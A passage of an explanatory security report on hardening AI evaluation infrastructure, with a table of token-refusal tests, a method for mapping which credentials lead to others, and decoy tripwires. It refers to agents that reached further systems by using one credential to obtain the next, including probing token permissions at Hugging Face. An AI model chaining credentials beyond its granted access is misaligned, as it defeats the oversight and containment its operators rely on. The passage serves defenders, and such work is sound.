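| An expired token | Keep a test token until its expiry and any grace period have passed | The service ignores the expiry |
| A token with the wrong audience | Request one for a different service | The service checks only the signature |
| A token from the wrong run | Start two test runs and use one run's token on the other's bucket | The permissions cover every run, or the service ignores them |
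| A valid token from the wrong network | Send it from a machine outside the evaluation network | The location rule is missing or exempts that route |
| A token from a run that has ended | Stop a test run early and use its token before it expires | The service doesn't learn that runs have closed |
| A token signed with a retired key | Keep a test token from before a key replacement and use it before it expires | The service still trusts the old key |

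The tests should use disposable buckets with invented data, so that a wrongly accepted request does no damage. The tester should read the service's log to confirm the reason for each refusal. Each service needs six tests and one correct request, so three services need 21 requests. An operator could automate these and run most of them before every evaluation.

The tests have to cover every function that accepts a token. A tester who sent forged tokens only to Artifactory's ordinary download function would have missed the flaw in its old renewal function. The tests should also have a run ask the issuer for three tokens: one for another run, one for a service missing from its record, and one with administrator rights. The issuer should refuse all three.

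A passed test can soon go out of date. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is adding automated checks to its research environment, and it recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break important security rules. These agents may find new flaws that a fixed list of tests for known kinds of mistake would miss.

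### Mapping which credentials lead to others

Refusal tests cover one credential at a time, but the July agents got as far as they did by using one credential to obtain the next. Delinea argues that security teams usually judge each weakness separately, and that agents have made it easy to find which weaknesses combine. An operator can look for these combinations before an agent exploits them.

Laurie suggests four questions about any workload that processes input from outside:

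- Which identities can it take on?
- Which credentials can it read, create or reuse?
- Which other systems accept those credentials?
- How quickly can the operator cancel that access without disrupting the business?

The answers to the first three questions can form a map in which each credential is a point, and an arrow runs from one credential to another if a holder of the first can obtain the second. The operator starts with every credential in the workload's files and environment variables, adds whatever those credentials give access to, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is the reach $R(c)$ defined earlier.

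A search for stored passwords will miss some of the ways an attacker can get from one credential to another. Permission to create pods can give access to the credentials of any identity those pods can use, and anyone with a signing key can make every credential that its issuer could make. Operators can look for these paths with a Kubernetes function that lists what an identity may do in a namespace. Agents used the same function at Hugging Face to find out what the storage driver's tokens allowed.

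The map also helps an operator decide what to fix first. Suppose 12 workloads can all obtain the same storage driver's token, and that token can be used to reach a Secret with 136 keys. The map has $12 \times 136 = 1{,}632$ pairs of a workload and a key it can reach. If there is no other route, removing the driver's permission to create pods removes every pair, while replacing one key with a narrower one improves only 12.

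Some arrows will be wrong, because a stored key may have expired or a service may reject it from that network. The operator can find these errors by trying each key on each internal service. For 136 keys and 40 services, that is 5,440 attempts, or about an hour and a half at one per second. To check keys for outside companies' services, the operator needs permission from those companies or can ask the person who created the key.

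An operator who can't immediately remove a risky route can place a decoy credential on it that grants no access. No workload or person has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so any attempt should alert a responder. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this general kind to its research environment.
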